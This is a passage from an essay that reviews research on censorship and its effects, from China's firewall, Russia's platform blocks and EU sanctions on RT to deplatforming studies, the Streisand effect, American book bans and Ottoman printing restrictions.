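More than 99 percent of the students knew that China censored the internet, but many doubted they would learn much from foreign newspapers that they hadn't learned from domestic ones. After reading the *New York Times* for a few months, students rated foreign news as more valuable and were willing to pay more for access. Because a $2.50 quiz was enough to get students started, Chen and Yang conclude that fear probably hadn't stopped them before. They acknowledge that habit, or the effort of visiting an unfamiliar site for the first time, could produce much the same pattern.

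They then used their results to simulate giving every student the same treatment. Free access alone would raise the share who knew about the Panama Papers by only 3 percentage points. Adding the encouragement would raise it by another 30, to 98 percent. The simulation assumes that the government would do nothing in response, which is unlikely.

So the firewall depends heavily on people not wanting what it blocks. But it also helps keep demand low, because it makes it very expensive for a foreign newspaper to win Chinese readers. Without it, the *New York Times* could run its own version of the encouragement campaign. I therefore don't read the experiment as evidence that the blocking is unnecessary.

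### China's filters at home and abroad

Bypassing the firewall is still cheap. For *Understanding the "Airport" Censorship Circumvention Ecosystem in China*, Habib, Wu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,667 people who regularly bypassed it between October 2024 and January 2025. More than half used "airports", underground services that sell access by subscription. People who used only airports paid a median of $2.80 a month. Habib and colleagues found 3,431 airports in operation, which often advertised access to Netflix and ChatGPT.

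Many "airports", the paid services that people in China use to get around state censorship, block some websites themselves. Of 15 that the researchers tested, 12 blocked websites about Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China outlawed in 1999, and nine blocked overseas news outlets. Customers may therefore pay to get past the state's filter and still be unable to open some foreign news sites. The operators may be trying to avoid the attention of the police. The researchers recruited survey respondents through anti-censorship forums, so the results cannot be used to estimate what share of the population uses airports.

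China's filtering also now varies by region. *CensorLess* (2026) notes that local governments have begun to run their own filters in addition to the national one. Henan, a province of nearly 100 million people, has had a filter since at least 2023, and at one point that filter blocked about ten times as many websites as the national firewall did.

Other governments can buy similar technology. In September 2025, a group of activist hackers published more than 500 gigabytes of files from Geedge Networks, a company founded by Fang Binxing, known as the father of the Great Firewall. *Geedge Cases* (Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues, 2026) lists Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Myanmar and Ethiopia among the company's foreign customers. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Internet Censorship Tools Exported Along Belt and Road*, Geedge can test features in China and then send them to these customers through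 software updates. A government can therefore run a sophisticated filter without developing one, but it still depends on Chinese engineers. Geedge employees in China manage the exported system remotely, according to Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025).

Companies outside China also supply censorship technology. Amnesty International's *Pakistan* (2025) reports that the country's first national firewall, installed in 2018, used Canadian technology. The Chinese company Geedge supplied the new version in 2023, with components from American and French companies. It can block websites and VPNs, and Pakistan runs a separate system for monitoring calls and messages. One journalist told Amnesty International that he went months without speaking to his family because he feared the authorities would target them.

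Sheffey and colleagues tested the world's million most popular web domains from inside several countries. Pakistan blocked 19,406 of them, China 7,821 and Myanmar 1,713. Pakistan's filter is not necessarily stricter than China's, because the researchers used a different test in China and the count weights Google the same as an obscure gambling site. The figures also don't show what people stopped reading.

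### Russia's blocks on platforms and messengers

In 2018, Russia tightly controlled television but left most of the internet open. That April it tried to block the messaging service Telegram and failed. The regulator blocked millions of Amazon and Google IP addresses, which broke unrelated websites, but Telegram kept working and gained Russian users. Russia lifted the ban in 2020. By then a new law had required internet providers to install state-controlled filtering equipment, which let the government slow down or block a single service.

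Russia used this power after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, blocking Facebook, Twitter and Instagram within weeks. Instagram's daily audience in Russia fell by more than half that year, although millions of people kept using it through VPNs. In 2024 YouTube became so slow that many Russians could hardly watch it. The state telecom company initially blamed Google for neglecting its equipment, which shows how easily a state can deny creating friction. YouTube lost viewers to Russian video services, but fewer than traffic figures suggest, because a Russian using a VPN appears to be in another country.

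The government then turned to private messages. In August 2025 it restricted calls on WhatsApp and Telegram, and from September it required sellers to install Max, a state-backed messenger, on new phones. In February 2026 it blocked WhatsApp, which had about 100 million Russian users, and began slowing Telegram. Offering a substitute makes evasion less attractive, as it did in China, where most people had domestic alternatives to the blocked sites. But moving to another app does not change people's opinions, though those who suspect that the state can read their messages on Max may write about them less.

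### Can filtering change what a generation believes?

In the American Economic Association's *Breaching the Great Firewall* (2019), Yang suggests that growing up with a blocked internet may itself create low demand for foreign information. If so, friction should become more effective over time, as fewer people remember and miss the blocked sites. But the Great Firewall had been operating for about 23 years by 2026, and no experiment has followed people for anything like that long. Nor can researchers compare China with a version of itself that has no firewall. People who grew up with the firewall also went through state schools and lived through rapid economic growth, either of which could have made them more loyal to the government.

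Outside information doesn't always weaken an autocracy. Chen and Yang cite a study by Holger Kern and Jens Hainmueller, which found that East Germans who watched West German television became more supportive of their own government. The government still fell in 1989, when East Germans could see on the same channels how many of their neighbours had joined protest marches.

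## What happens when democracies ban propaganda or remove extremists?

When governments or internet companies in democracies remove propagandists and extremists, the audience usually shrinks where the ban applies, and part of it moves elsewhere. Researchers know much less about whether anyone changes their mind, because they have seldom asked the same people what they believed before and after a ban. They can more easily measure how many people see something (its reach) and what those people then post, share or visit (their behaviour).

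### The European Union's ban on Russian outlets

On 2 March 2022, six days after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the European Union banned the Russian state outlets Russia Today (RT) and Sputnik on every channel, including social media. *Censorship in Democracy* (Caesmann, Goldzycher and colleagues, 2024) compared tweets from five countries under the ban (Austria, France, Germany, Ireland and Italy) with tweets from Switzerland and the United Kingdom, which had not yet restricted the outlets. It covered 775,616 English-language tweets about the war, posted by 133,276 users between 19 February and 15 March.

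A language model converted each tweet into a list of numbers, so that the researchers could measure how similar its wording was to tweets from the Russian and Ukrainian governments. They then gave it a score:

slant = (similarity to Russian tweets + 1) ÷ (similarity to Ukrainian tweets + 1) − 1

A tweet with a similarity of 0.8 to the Russian side and 0.6 to the Ukrainian side would score about 0.13, and a tweet equally close to both would score zero. The study rescaled the scores so that one unit equals one standard deviation, then estimated the ban's effect with a difference-in-differences comparison. Only 3.7 percent of users had replied to or retweeted RT or Sputnik before the ban.

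| | Users who had interacted with RT or Sputnik | Other users |
|---|---|---|
| Average slant before the ban | −0.068 | −0.199 |
| Estimated effect on slant | −0.043 | −0.034 |
| Effect relative to the earlier average | 63.1% | 17.3% |
| Effect on the pro-Russian share of retweets | −1.4 points (not significant) | −3.8 points |

The percentages make the ban look more powerful than it was. Both groups already leaned slightly towards Ukraine on average, so the 63.1 percent "reduction" in pro-Russian slant means that this lean became slightly stronger. In absolute terms, the two groups moved by almost the same amount, about 4 percent of a standard deviation. The effect was larger, at 15 percent of a standard deviation, among the quarter of RT and Sputnik's contacts who had been most pro-Russian. The other three-quarters showed no clear change.

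The effect on people who had interacted with the outlets was strongest in the first five days and was no longer statistically significant from the sixth. Caesmann and colleagues conclude that it faded within two weeks. But their weekly estimates, 0.050 in the first week and 0.034 in the second, have margins of error wide enough that the effect may have faded only partly. They could not track it for longer because the United Kingdom joined the ban in mid-March, which removed most of the comparison group, and Twitter later ended free access for researchers.

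Other users may have supplied some of the missing material, as printers in Lyon and Holland did when Paris banned books. Among users who were already spreading clearly pro-Russian material, the moderately active ones cut back, but the most active seemed unaffected. A handful at the very top may have written more of it.

English tweets are also a poor sample of what Germans, Italians or Austrians said about the war. Users who stopped sharing RT's claims may still have believed them, and stopped only because they had no RT posts left to share or worried about losing their accounts.

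### Could Europeans still reach the banned outlets?

Twitter hid RT and Sputnik accounts from users it identified as being in the EU, even if they used a VPN. Elsewhere, the ban was incomplete from the start. Euronews reported in May 2022 that EU users could still see articles from both outlets on social media. *Internet sanctions on Russian media*, by OONI, which measures internet censorship, found that blocking varied widely between and within member states.

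Enforcement was still patchy three years later. *Holding the line* (2025), a report by ISD, a think tank that studies extremism, tested 58 web domains belonging to sanctioned Russian media through the three largest internet providers in each of Germany, France, Italy, Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia. The providers blocked 247 of 1,044 attempts, or fewer than a quarter. Nine of the 18 providers blocked RT's main site, and only one blocked Sputnik's English-language site. Slovak providers blocked nothing, because the country's legal power to order such blocks had expired in September 2022.

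The EU's sanctions are hard to enforce partly because they name media companies but not their web addresses, so each internet provider has to work out which sites to block. Most providers block a site by refusing to look up its address. Many phones and browsers use another company's lookup service by default, so their owners can get past the block without knowing it exists. A European reader of RT may therefore face none of the inconvenience that China's firewall relies on to deter people.

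But audiences were sometimes larger where blocking was stricter. German providers enforced the ban most consistently, yet five of the domains each drew more than 50,000 visitors a month from Germany. In Italy, where two of the three providers blocked nothing, no domain drew more than 30,000. The comparison is rough, because Germany is larger and RT publishes in German, but it suggests that demand mattered at least as much as access. The Beijing students who ignored free access to foreign news are a clearer example.

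ISD had no matching figures from before 2022, so its audit can't measure how much of its audience RT lost. The ban also took RT off European television, which the website tests didn't measure, and RT's French channel closed in 2023 after the authorities froze its bank accounts. A small group still promoted the sanctioned domains on X, formerly Twitter. In May 2025, about 2,450 accounts posted 49,100 links to them, an average of 20 each.

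### Removing extremists from large platforms

Deplatforming means removing a person or group from an online service. Private companies rather than states do most of it, but it shows what happens when people lose one channel and remain free to look for another.

After Donald Trump's supporters stormed the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Twitter banned Trump's account and about 70,000 others within a week. *Banning misinformation tweeters improved online discourse* (Danelski 2024) describes a study by Stefan McCabe and colleagues of about 550,000 American users matched to voter records. Twitter banned only 1,361 of them, but according to Scimex's *Mass Twitter bans after January 6 riots reduced misinformation*, the banned users had shared almost a quarter of the group's misinformation.

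Before the bans, people who followed the banned accounts shared more links to misinformation sites than the average user in the study, and afterwards they shared fewer. Of the roughly 650 users who had been spreading QAnon, a conspiracy theory in which Trump fights a secret ring of child abusers, only about 200 were still doing so two weeks later.

Misinformation on Twitter clearly fell, but the causes are harder to separate. The riot may have embarrassed some of Trump's supporters, and he left office two weeks later. Twitter also acted against all the accounts at about the same time, so there was no unaffected group of users for comparison. The reduction was also uneven. *Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2025) reports that vaccine-sceptical content fell sharply in the community that included Trump's account but rose among other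 right-wing accounts.

Facebook offers a better comparison because it removed the leaders of hate groups at different times. *Disrupting hate* (Thomas and Wahedi, 2023) studied six of these operations, each of which removed several hundred core members at once. It followed 26,359 people who had seen or responded to the members' posts, and compared the audiences of groups Facebook had already acted against with the audiences of groups it had not. These people had been seeing an average of 4.9 hateful posts a day, and after a removal they saw nearly half a post fewer, a drop of about a tenth. The drop remained even when the count excluded posts by the removed members, so the audience had not simply found the same material elsewhere on Facebook.

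The removals briefly backfired among the people who had viewed the leaders' posts most often. At first these people saw and wrote more hateful content, but within two months they too saw and wrote less of it than before the removals. In a study that followed only the most loyal supporters and ended after a few weeks, the removals would have looked like a failure. Thomas and Wahedi's study is better evidence for targeting well-connected people than Ormerod and Roach could find for the Inquisition, because Thomas and Wahedi could observe who was in contact with whom. But both worked at Meta, which owns Facebook and does not share the individual data, and they could not see what people did on other sites.

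### Where did the audience go?

Parler, a social network popular with the American far right, was offline from 11 January to 25 February 2021 after Amazon stopped hosting it. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2023) used browsing records from people who let the ratings company Nielsen track their devices. It compared 344 Parler users with 652 similar people who used other fringe sites, such as Gab and Rumble.

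After Parler went offline, its users became 10.9 percentage points more likely to visit another fringe site on a given day on a computer, and 15.9 points more likely on a phone. Their total use of fringe sites did not fall significantly. These browsing records include people who read without posting, whom studies of posts miss, but the sample is too small to rule out a modest decline.

Removing one famous person seems to have driven fewer people to other sites. *Deplatforming Donald Trump influences platform migration between Twitter and alternative sites* (Wei and Yang, 2025) analysed the desktop browsing of 12,400 American Twitter users. Their visits to alternative social networks and news sites rose by about 6 percent after Twitter banned Trump, then tapered off. Alternative social networks such as Gab and BitChute gained noticeably only among readers of right-leaning news. People who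 began using alternative sites mostly kept using Twitter as well.

Banned users who move to another platform can become more extreme. Research described by Good Authority, a political science site, found that users banned from Twitter went on to post more than three times as much hate speech on Gab, while similar users who kept their Twitter accounts did not change. Researchers at Binghamton University also found that banned users who moved to Gab became more active and toxic, though their potential audience was smaller.

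Suppose a banned speaker had 100,000 followers and posted once a day, then moved to a new site with 10,000 of them and posted three times a day. Daily views fall from 100,000 to 30,000, but each remaining follower sees three times as many posts. Recruitment probably suffers, since few newcomers visit the new site. The risk of violence could still rise if it comes mainly from the most committed followers.

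### Did anyone change their mind?

In *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users*, Buntain and Snegovaya (2025) studied 793 Twitter users they had surveyed about their politics before the Capitol riot. They scored the users each day by the political slant of the news sites they linked to, and compared most of them with Reddit accounts that had shared similar news in 2020. Just after the bans, the Twitter users' links became more extreme, by about as much as switching from the *Washington Post* to the more left-wing *HuffPost*. The links returned to their earlier level within a few weeks and kept moving towards the centre for the rest of 2021. The Reddit accounts showed no such long-term trend.

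The survey asked about ideology only once, so this study too can show only a change in what people shared. The results also cover only people who stayed active on Twitter, and conservatives were more likely to leave. Buntain and Snegovaya warn against treating the results as proof that the bans made what people shared more moderate.

Deciding to seek help in leaving a movement is closer to a change of belief. Russo, Styzcen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Content Moderation Lead Users Away from Fringe Movements?*, studied a Reddit forum for people trying to leave the "manosphere", a set of online movements hostile to feminism and often to women. Reddit banned two of the movement's large forums, r/Braincels in 2019 and r/MGTOW in 2021. Compared with the level predicted from 48 similar forums, activity in the recovery forum rose by 88.4 percent after the first ban and 64.5 percent after the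 second. The number of first-time participants rose by 174.3 percent after the first and 31.6 percent after the second.

Reddit's quarantines, which hid a forum from searches and made visitors click through a warning, had little effect on the recovery forum. This is an exception to the Chinese evidence on friction. A quarantine may keep newcomers away, but regular members already know where the forum is and have a reason to click.

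The recovery forum was small, with 12,720 users in the data against more than 50,000 in r/Braincels and 120,000 in r/MGTOW. Its activity could have nearly doubled even if most members of the larger forums kept their views or took them to another site. Some newcomers may also have wanted company or an argument more than help leaving those communities.

A movement can also decay without giving up its doctrine. *From Fortress to Grift-Shop*, a 2026 conference paper, follows 237 QAnon channels on Telegram for five years after the mass bans. At first every active channel belonged to one connected network, but by 2025 the largest connected group contained only 32 percent of active channels. Core QAnon ideas still made up about 28 percent of messages, the same share as at the start, while cryptocurrency scams, Trump merchandise and health products had grown to about 32 percent. QAnon's failed prophecies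 may have contributed as much to the decline as the bans did, but this is hard to determine without a similar, unbanned movement for comparison.

### West Germany after Nazism

West Germany's bans lasted much longer, and they followed Nazi Germany's total defeat. The Allies outlawed the Nazi Party in 1945 and required every new party to get a licence. They refused licences to parties that appeared too far right, according to The Local's *The party that tried to bring back Nazism* (2018). German History in Documents and Images' *The "Action Program" of the Socialist Reich Party (SRP)* notes that people on the far right knew they had to use the language of conservatism in their programmes to get a licence.

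Two openly Nazi members of parliament helped to found the Socialist Reich Party in October 1949, and the party soon stopped disguising its Nazi views. In 1951 it won 11 percent of the vote in the state of Lower Saxony, and 30 percent in some local districts. The Federal Constitutional Court banned it in October 1952, then banned the Communist Party in August 1956. German criminal law also forbids displaying Nazi symbols in public, except for purposes such as teaching and art.

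The 1952 ban probably broke up a growing organisation. Many of the party's supporters turned to the Deutsche Reichspartei, which won only 1.1 percent in the 1953 federal election, and others moved to more respectable right-wing parties. The Communist ban is weaker evidence, because the party's vote had already fallen from 5.7 percent in 1949 to 2.2 percent in 1953. The new legal party that communists founded in 1968 never won even half a percent in a federal election.

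Surveys show that Nazi sympathies long outlasted the party. American occupation officials repeatedly asked Germans in their zone whether National Socialism had been a bad idea, or a good idea badly carried out. Between November 1945 and December 1946 an average of 47 percent chose "a good idea badly carried out", and in August 1947, after more than two years of prohibition, 55 percent did. In 1955 the Allensbach Institute, a German polling organisation, found that 48 percent thought Hitler would have been one of Germany's greatest statesmen but for the war. By 1967 that had fallen to 32 percent. Seneca Learning's *Political Dissent from the Right, 1949-1989* mentions a 1981 study that found right-wing sympathies in 13 percent of respondents, but that is a broader question, so the result doesn't extend the trend.

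Some of the decline came from older people dying. The economists Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth reported in 2015 that Germans who had grown up under the Nazis were still much more antisemitic in surveys from 1996 and 2006 than those born earlier or later. Half a century of bans had not undone what they learned as children. Later generations learned less of it, and the bans may have helped by keeping Nazi teachers' manuals, youth groups and newspapers from reaching them.

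But those generations also grew up under different conditions. Defeat had discredited Hitler's promises, foreign armies remained in Germany, and income per person more than doubled between 1950 and 1965. Schools gradually taught more about Nazi crimes, and newspapers covered those crimes during the Frankfurt trial of Auschwitz staff from 1963 to 1965. The symbol laws applied nationwide, so researchers cannot compare a region that had them with one that did not. The laws may also have led people to hide their real views in surveys.

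Italy is an imperfect comparison with West Germany. It had also lost the war and grown rich afterwards, but it let the Italian Social Movement, which former Fascists had founded in 1946, stay in parliament for decades, although a 1952 law banned reviving the Fascist Party. In 1968 the Italian party won 24 seats with about 4.5 percent of the vote. The next year West Germany's National Democratic Party, a legal far-right party, won 4.3 percent but no seats, because West Germany required 5 percent to enter parliament. The electoral rules explain this difference better than West Germany's stricter bans do.

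## When does a ban draw attention to what it bans?

A ban can bring a book, website or speaker a larger audience. Researchers have found this mostly where the ban was sudden and well publicised and people could easily get around it. Obscure bans seem to attract little extra interest, and the interest can fade quickly even after famous ones.

### The Streisand effect

In 2003 the singer Barbra Streisand sued an environmental activist for $50 million because his website included an aerial photograph of her house in Malibu. Before the lawsuit, people had downloaded the picture six times, including twice for her lawyers. She lost, and *Resistance Censorship is Futile* (Nabi, 2014) reports that the news coverage brought the site more than a million visitors. The blogger Mike Masnick coined the term "Streisand effect" in 2005, when a beach resort demanded that a website of urinal photographs stop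 using its name.

Part of the effect is curiosity, since an attempt to ban a photograph can tell people that it exists. Another part may be reactance, the psychologist Jack Brehm's 1966 term for the urge to recover a threatened freedom. In a 1973 experiment, Stephen Worchel and Susan Arnold told students that a speech they were due to hear had been censored. The students became keener to hear it and moved towards the opinion they expected it to express.

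People may also infer that the censor has something to hide. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a minister took bribes. If a website makes that claim, the reader expects the government to block it 60 percent of the time if the claim is true, but only 20 percent of the time if it is false. If the government blocks the site, the reader's estimate rises to about 43 percent. A government that blocks every such website reveals nothing by blocking one more, so routine censorship should arouse less suspicion than a rare ban.

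A ban can also teach people to evade controls. Someone who learns to get around one block, perhaps just to keep up with friends, can then reach everything else the government has blocked.

### What happened when China blocked Instagram

China blocked Instagram on 29 September 2014, three days after protesters in Hong Kong began sit-ins over election rules. The government was reportedly worried about pictures of police using tear gas. Anyone who posted from mainland China after that date had to be using a VPN or a similar tool, so Hobbs and Roberts could count evaders. They collected 419,279 posts that users had tagged with a mainland location. The average number of people posting each day fell from 6,368 to 3,376, about 53 percent of the earlier number.

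An app called VPN Express rose overnight from 1,229th to sixth among iPhone downloads in China. At one point that day, members of an Instagram discussion forum were posting several new VPN tutorials a minute, according to ChinaFile's *They Can Take Our Freedom, But They Will Never Take Our Instagram*.

Many of these people then explored other blocked sites. China had blocked Twitter since 2009, but the number of new Twitter accounts created in China jumped by more than 600 percent on the day of the Instagram block. Almost 80 percent of the accounts these new users first followed were in entertainment, the arts or sport, but by their second day they were mentioning Hong Kong politics about as often as established users did. Blocked pages on Chinese-language Wikipedia, including those about the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown, also gained readers.

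The protests probably don't explain the jump. Twitter use in mainland China barely changed during the first two days of the protests, and it did not jump in Hong Kong, where Instagram remained available.

Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect. It differs from the Streisand effect because Instagram lost nearly half its active users in China. If the government mainly wanted fewer people to see the Hong Kong photographs that week, the block may have worked. But it backfired by giving millions of people access to other material that the government had blocked for years. The estimate that 8 to 16 million people kept using Instagram is rough because it relies on guesses about how many people tag their location.

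A crisis can also lead people to censored material, even without a new ban. *COVID-19 Increased Censorship Circumvention and Access to Sensitive Topics in China* (Chang, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) found that people who evaded censorship during the pandemic also encountered sensitive material unrelated to the disease.

### Blocked videos in Pakistan and Turkey

Nabi's study, an early attempt to measure the Streisand effect in state censorship, offers much weaker evidence. Nabi used archived rankings of each country's most visited websites to argue that blocking YouTube had made little difference. In Turkey, YouTube rose from eighth to fifth place during a ban that lasted from 2008 to 2010. But in Pakistan it fell from fourth in September 2011, a year before a long ban began, to between ninth and eleventh in 2013 and 2014. That could be a large loss of visitors, since the top few websites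 usually receive far more traffic than those just below them.

Nabi also found that Pakistanis searched more for *Fitna*, a Dutch film attacking Islam, after their government blocked YouTube over it in February 2008. But only the trailer was out then, and the film's release in late March made news around the world, so searches would probably have risen anyway. In Turkey, views of a leaked recording of the prime minister rose in March 2014, the month the government blocked Twitter and YouTube, but the local elections on 30 March may also have increased interest in it.

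In two other Pakistani cases, the upload and the block were too close together to tell from weekly search data which one caused the interest. Nabi acknowledges these gaps, and also that censorship does not always cause a Streisand effect. The evidence on evasion is somewhat better, because searches for tools to get around the blocks rose after bans in both countries.

### Banned books in American libraries

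American school boards and libraries removed books in unusual numbers from 2021, mainly books about race, gender and sexuality. *Book Bans in American Libraries* (Ananthakrishnan, Basavaraj and colleagues, 2025) uses lending records from 38 states for January 2021 to June 2022 to compare banned books with other titles that had been about equally popular. The comparison is a difference-in-differences, with each book treated as banned from its first ban anywhere in the country. Loans of both groups had followed similar trends before the bans.

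Loans of the 25 titles that school boards and libraries had banned most often rose by 12 percent, relative to the comparison books, over the six months after the first ban. Loans of the other banned books barely rose.

| Banned books | Estimated change in loans |
|---|---|
| All 468 | +1.6% |
| The 25 banned most often | +12% |
| The other 443 | +1.1% (may be zero) |
| Among the 25, those by less experienced authors | about +25% |
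| Among the 25, those by more experienced authors | no clear change |

The 25 titles received more press coverage and more discussion on Twitter than the others. Most of the remaining books had been banned only in groups of eight or more, so any attention a ban received was split among them. Even among the 25, only the books most visible on Twitter gained readers. This suggests that the main cause was publicity, which helps an unknown author more than a famous one.

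Loans of the banned books also rose by about 11 percent in states with no bans. In Seattle, where the public library's records include borrowers' ages, children borrowed about 19 percent more of them. The increase came mainly from children who had not recently borrowed books on race or gender.

But these were local bans, and a reader in Seattle could borrow a book that a school in Texas had removed. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues warn that a nationwide ban might have a different effect. The lending records did not identify individual libraries, so the researchers could not tell whether pupils at the affected schools read the books less. A loan also does not show that the borrower finished the book or agreed with it.

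The bans may also have helped some politicians raise money. Republican candidates began mentioning them more in fundraising emails, and in Republican-leaning states their small donations rose by about 30 percent relative to those of Democrats. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a politician can benefit from a ban even if it fails to reduce reading.

### Saudi critics and their followers

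Saudi Arabia imprisoned dozens of prominent clerics and activists for what they wrote online between 2010 and 2017. In *How Saudi Crackdowns Fail to Silence Online Dissent*, Pan and Siegel (2020) had Arabic speakers rate tweets about the regime from −1 (critical) to 1 (supportive). The prisoners' tweets averaged about −0.7 in the month before their arrest and 0.15 in the month after their release. Over the following year they became critical again, though less so than before. The former prisoners also tweeted less and almost entirely stopped mentioning protests.

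Their followers, by contrast, criticized the monarchy, its policies and Saudi society more after the releases. Pan and Siegel found this in a sample of about 30,000 people who had replied to, mentioned or retweeted the prisoners, though some of the increases were small enough to be due to chance. Fourteen similar critics who had stayed out of prison did not change what they wrote or how often they tweeted.

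The sample probably exaggerates the backlash. It included only people who had interacted with a prisoner's account both before and after the arrest, so it left out anyone who was frightened into stopping. It also left out 13 of the 49 imprisoned critics the researchers identified, because those 13 no longer had active Twitter accounts. Some of them may have been the critics whom prison silenced most completely.

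Pan and Siegel expect backlash when the target is famous, the punishment is public and ordinary supporters don't think they will be next. They expect less backlash where the government can quickly delete angry responses, as China's can. Saudi Arabia has since become harsher. Freedom House's *Saudi Arabia* reports prison sentences of several decades for social media posts, and one death sentence. Ordinary supporters may now have much more reason to fear that they will be next.

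### Does censorship usually fail?

Jacob Mchangama, a Danish lawyer who founded the think tank The Future of Free Speech, argues that attempts to silence ideas often amplify them. On the website Big Think, he gives examples ranging from the crucifixion of Jesus to Streisand's house. He also defends free speech for its benefits, so his case does not depend entirely on censorship failing.

Karl Marx is a common example in this debate. *The Age of Reaction*, an episode of Mchangama's podcast Free Speech History, describes Marx's "uphill battle" against censorship in Germany. In 1842 Marx became editor of the *Rheinische Zeitung*, a liberal newspaper in Cologne. The Prussian government closed the paper in 1843 after the Russian emperor complained about an article, and Marx left for Paris. Hansson writes in *Karl Marx and Freedom of the Press* that press repression was the main reason Marx spent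 most of his adult life in exile.

*A Free Speech Lesson From Karl Marx* (Root, 2025) argues that the censors made Marx more radical and helped to spread his ideas. Root suggests that he might have remained a journalist if they had left him alone. That is possible, since he became a communist in the two years after the ban. But the ban did close his newspaper, and many other German writers lost their jobs because of censorship without becoming famous.

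A later German prosecution backfired more clearly. Few Germans had read *The Communist Manifesto* before 1872, when prosecutors at a treason trial in Leipzig read it into the record. Socialists could then legally reprint it as part of the proceedings. The English publisher Richard Carlile had used a similar trick in 1819, when he read Thomas Paine's banned *Age of Reason* aloud at his own trial.

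Mchangama's podcast also covers a more successful censor, Otto von Bismarck, whose Anti-Socialist Law suppressed Germany's socialist newspapers from 1878 to 1890. The socialists' vote fell from about 437,000 in 1878 to 312,000 in 1881, then rose to 1.4 million in 1890. The law failed to stop the movement but may have slowed it, because Germany's industrial workforce was growing quickly and socialists could still stand for parliament.

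Mchangama does not claim that suppression fails everywhere. In a conversation with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, he said that technology has made information easier to share, at least in democracies, but that China is "probably a different story".

The larger problem is survivorship bias, because people remember the bans that made something famous. In the library study, someone who looked only at the 25 best-known titles would conclude that a ban raises borrowing by 12 percent, but the estimate for all 468 titles is 1.6 percent.

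Research methods can add to the bias. Researchers can easily compare behaviour before and after a sudden ban, but sudden bans are also the most likely to provoke evasion. China slowed Google for about four years before blocking it completely in 2014, perhaps so that users would drift to other services. Any effect of such a gradual change is much harder to measure, so skilful censors may be under-represented among the cases researchers study.

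### Which bans backfire, and for how long?

Sudden bans are riskier for a censor because they interrupt habits before people have found a substitute. Banning something popular is riskier for the same reason. Millions of people learned to use a VPN for Instagram, but few would have done so for an obscure blog. A ban can also draw attention through publicity, and in that case little-known material has more to gain, provided the ban becomes news. In both cases people need an easy and fairly safe way to get the banned material, or the ban can make them curious but leave them unable to read it.

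The extra attention often doesn't last. Google searches for the Saudi prisoners rose sharply after their arrests and soon returned to normal. American library loans of banned books stayed higher for at least six months, but new bans kept putting the same books back in the news. The Chinese government began making VPNs harder to use within a few months of blocking Instagram.

Some of the new audience can remain, though. After the Chinese dissident Liu Xiaobo died in July 2017, Hobbs and Roberts checked when the people discussing him in Chinese on Twitter had joined. About three times as many as expected had signed up in the week after the Instagram block. Total sign-ups had risen about sixfold, so these newcomers were only about half as likely as usual to join the discussion. There were still enough of them to enlarge it.

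A censor may accept a brief surge in attention in exchange for a long decline. Suppose a book sells 100 copies a month. A ban doubles its sales for six months, and then sales fall to 50 a month for ten years because shops stop stocking it. The ban adds 600 sales at first but removes 6,000 later. But one week of extra attention may be enough to harm a government trying to get through an election or a protest.

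## What happens when states restrict a way of persuading instead of an idea?

States have managed to restrict a method of persuasion when only a few firms could use it and officials could easily recognize it. But the persuaders often switched to another method, and some rules favoured one side even though they didn't mention any idea. A rule against optimizing AI systems to change beliefs would also restrict a method, so limits on presses, advertisements and broadcasts are useful precedents.

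### Ottoman limits on printing

Many histories say that Sultan Bayezid II banned printing in Arabic script in 1485, on pain of death, and that his son Selim I renewed the ban in 1515. Ottoman Turkish was also written in that script. The historian Kathryn Schwartz doubted the story. In an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?* (2023), she argues that scholars have judged Ottoman printing by Europe's experience.

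According to Blair (2023), who taught Schwartz, historians had mentioned four Ottoman bans on printing, but Schwartz found evidence of only two decrees about printing, and neither was a ban. A 1588 decree protected European merchants who sold Arabic books, and a 1727 decree allowed İbrahim Müteferrika to open a press in Istanbul. Schwartz traced the story of a ban to a 1584 French book by André Thevet, an unreliable traveller who gave no evidence for it.

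The Ottomans probably did restrict printing in Arabic type. *The Müteferrika Press* (Sabev, 2025) cites a French naturalist who visited Istanbul in the 1540s and wrote that Jewish printers there could not use Arabic type. In 1634 a Jewish book collector planned to print an Arabic text in Hebrew letters for the same reason. Officials also watched imports. Around 1720 a deputy judge in a Syrian town had orders to seize printed books from Europe and send them to Istanbul for examination.

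Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin (2010), in *The Political Economy of Mass Printing*, also think the restriction was real, whatever the truth about the decrees. According to the permission of 1727, printing would be "unveiled like a bride", which suggests that something had kept it hidden. Jews had printed in Hebrew letters in Istanbul since 1493, and Armenians in their own alphabet since the 1560s. A ban on a script was easier to enforce than a ban on particular titles, because an inspector could recognize Arabic type without reading any books.

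Their explanation is that the sultans needed Muslim religious scholars to persuade people that the sultan had a right to rule and to collect taxes. These scholars taught mostly by word of mouth, and cheap books would have let people learn without them. In a simplified form of the model:

ruler's revenue = output × share collected

Suppose the economy produces goods worth 1,000 coins and the sultan collects 20 percent, or 200 coins. If printing raised output to 1,100 but weakened the scholars so much that he could collect only 17 percent, he would receive 187. His subjects would be richer, but he would have a reason to keep the presses out. If printing threatened his legitimacy less, he might do best to allow some uses and forbid others.

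Guns raised both output and the share of it a ruler could collect, and the Ottomans adopted them quickly. European rulers already depended less on the Church when printing arrived, and printers they drove out could move to a neighbouring state. Coşgel and colleagues think the sultan relaxed the restriction on printing in the 1720s because religious scholars had by then lost much of their reputation and provincial notables had become another source of support.

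This fits the timing, but there is little direct evidence that the scholars opposed printing. *Reconsidering the Role of Ulema and Scribal Actors in the Ottoman Transition* (Başaran, 2023) shows that they helped run it. A legal opinion from the empire's chief jurist excluded Islamic law and theology from the new press and appointed three judges to check its texts. After Müteferrika died, it was mainly senior religious scholars who revived the business.

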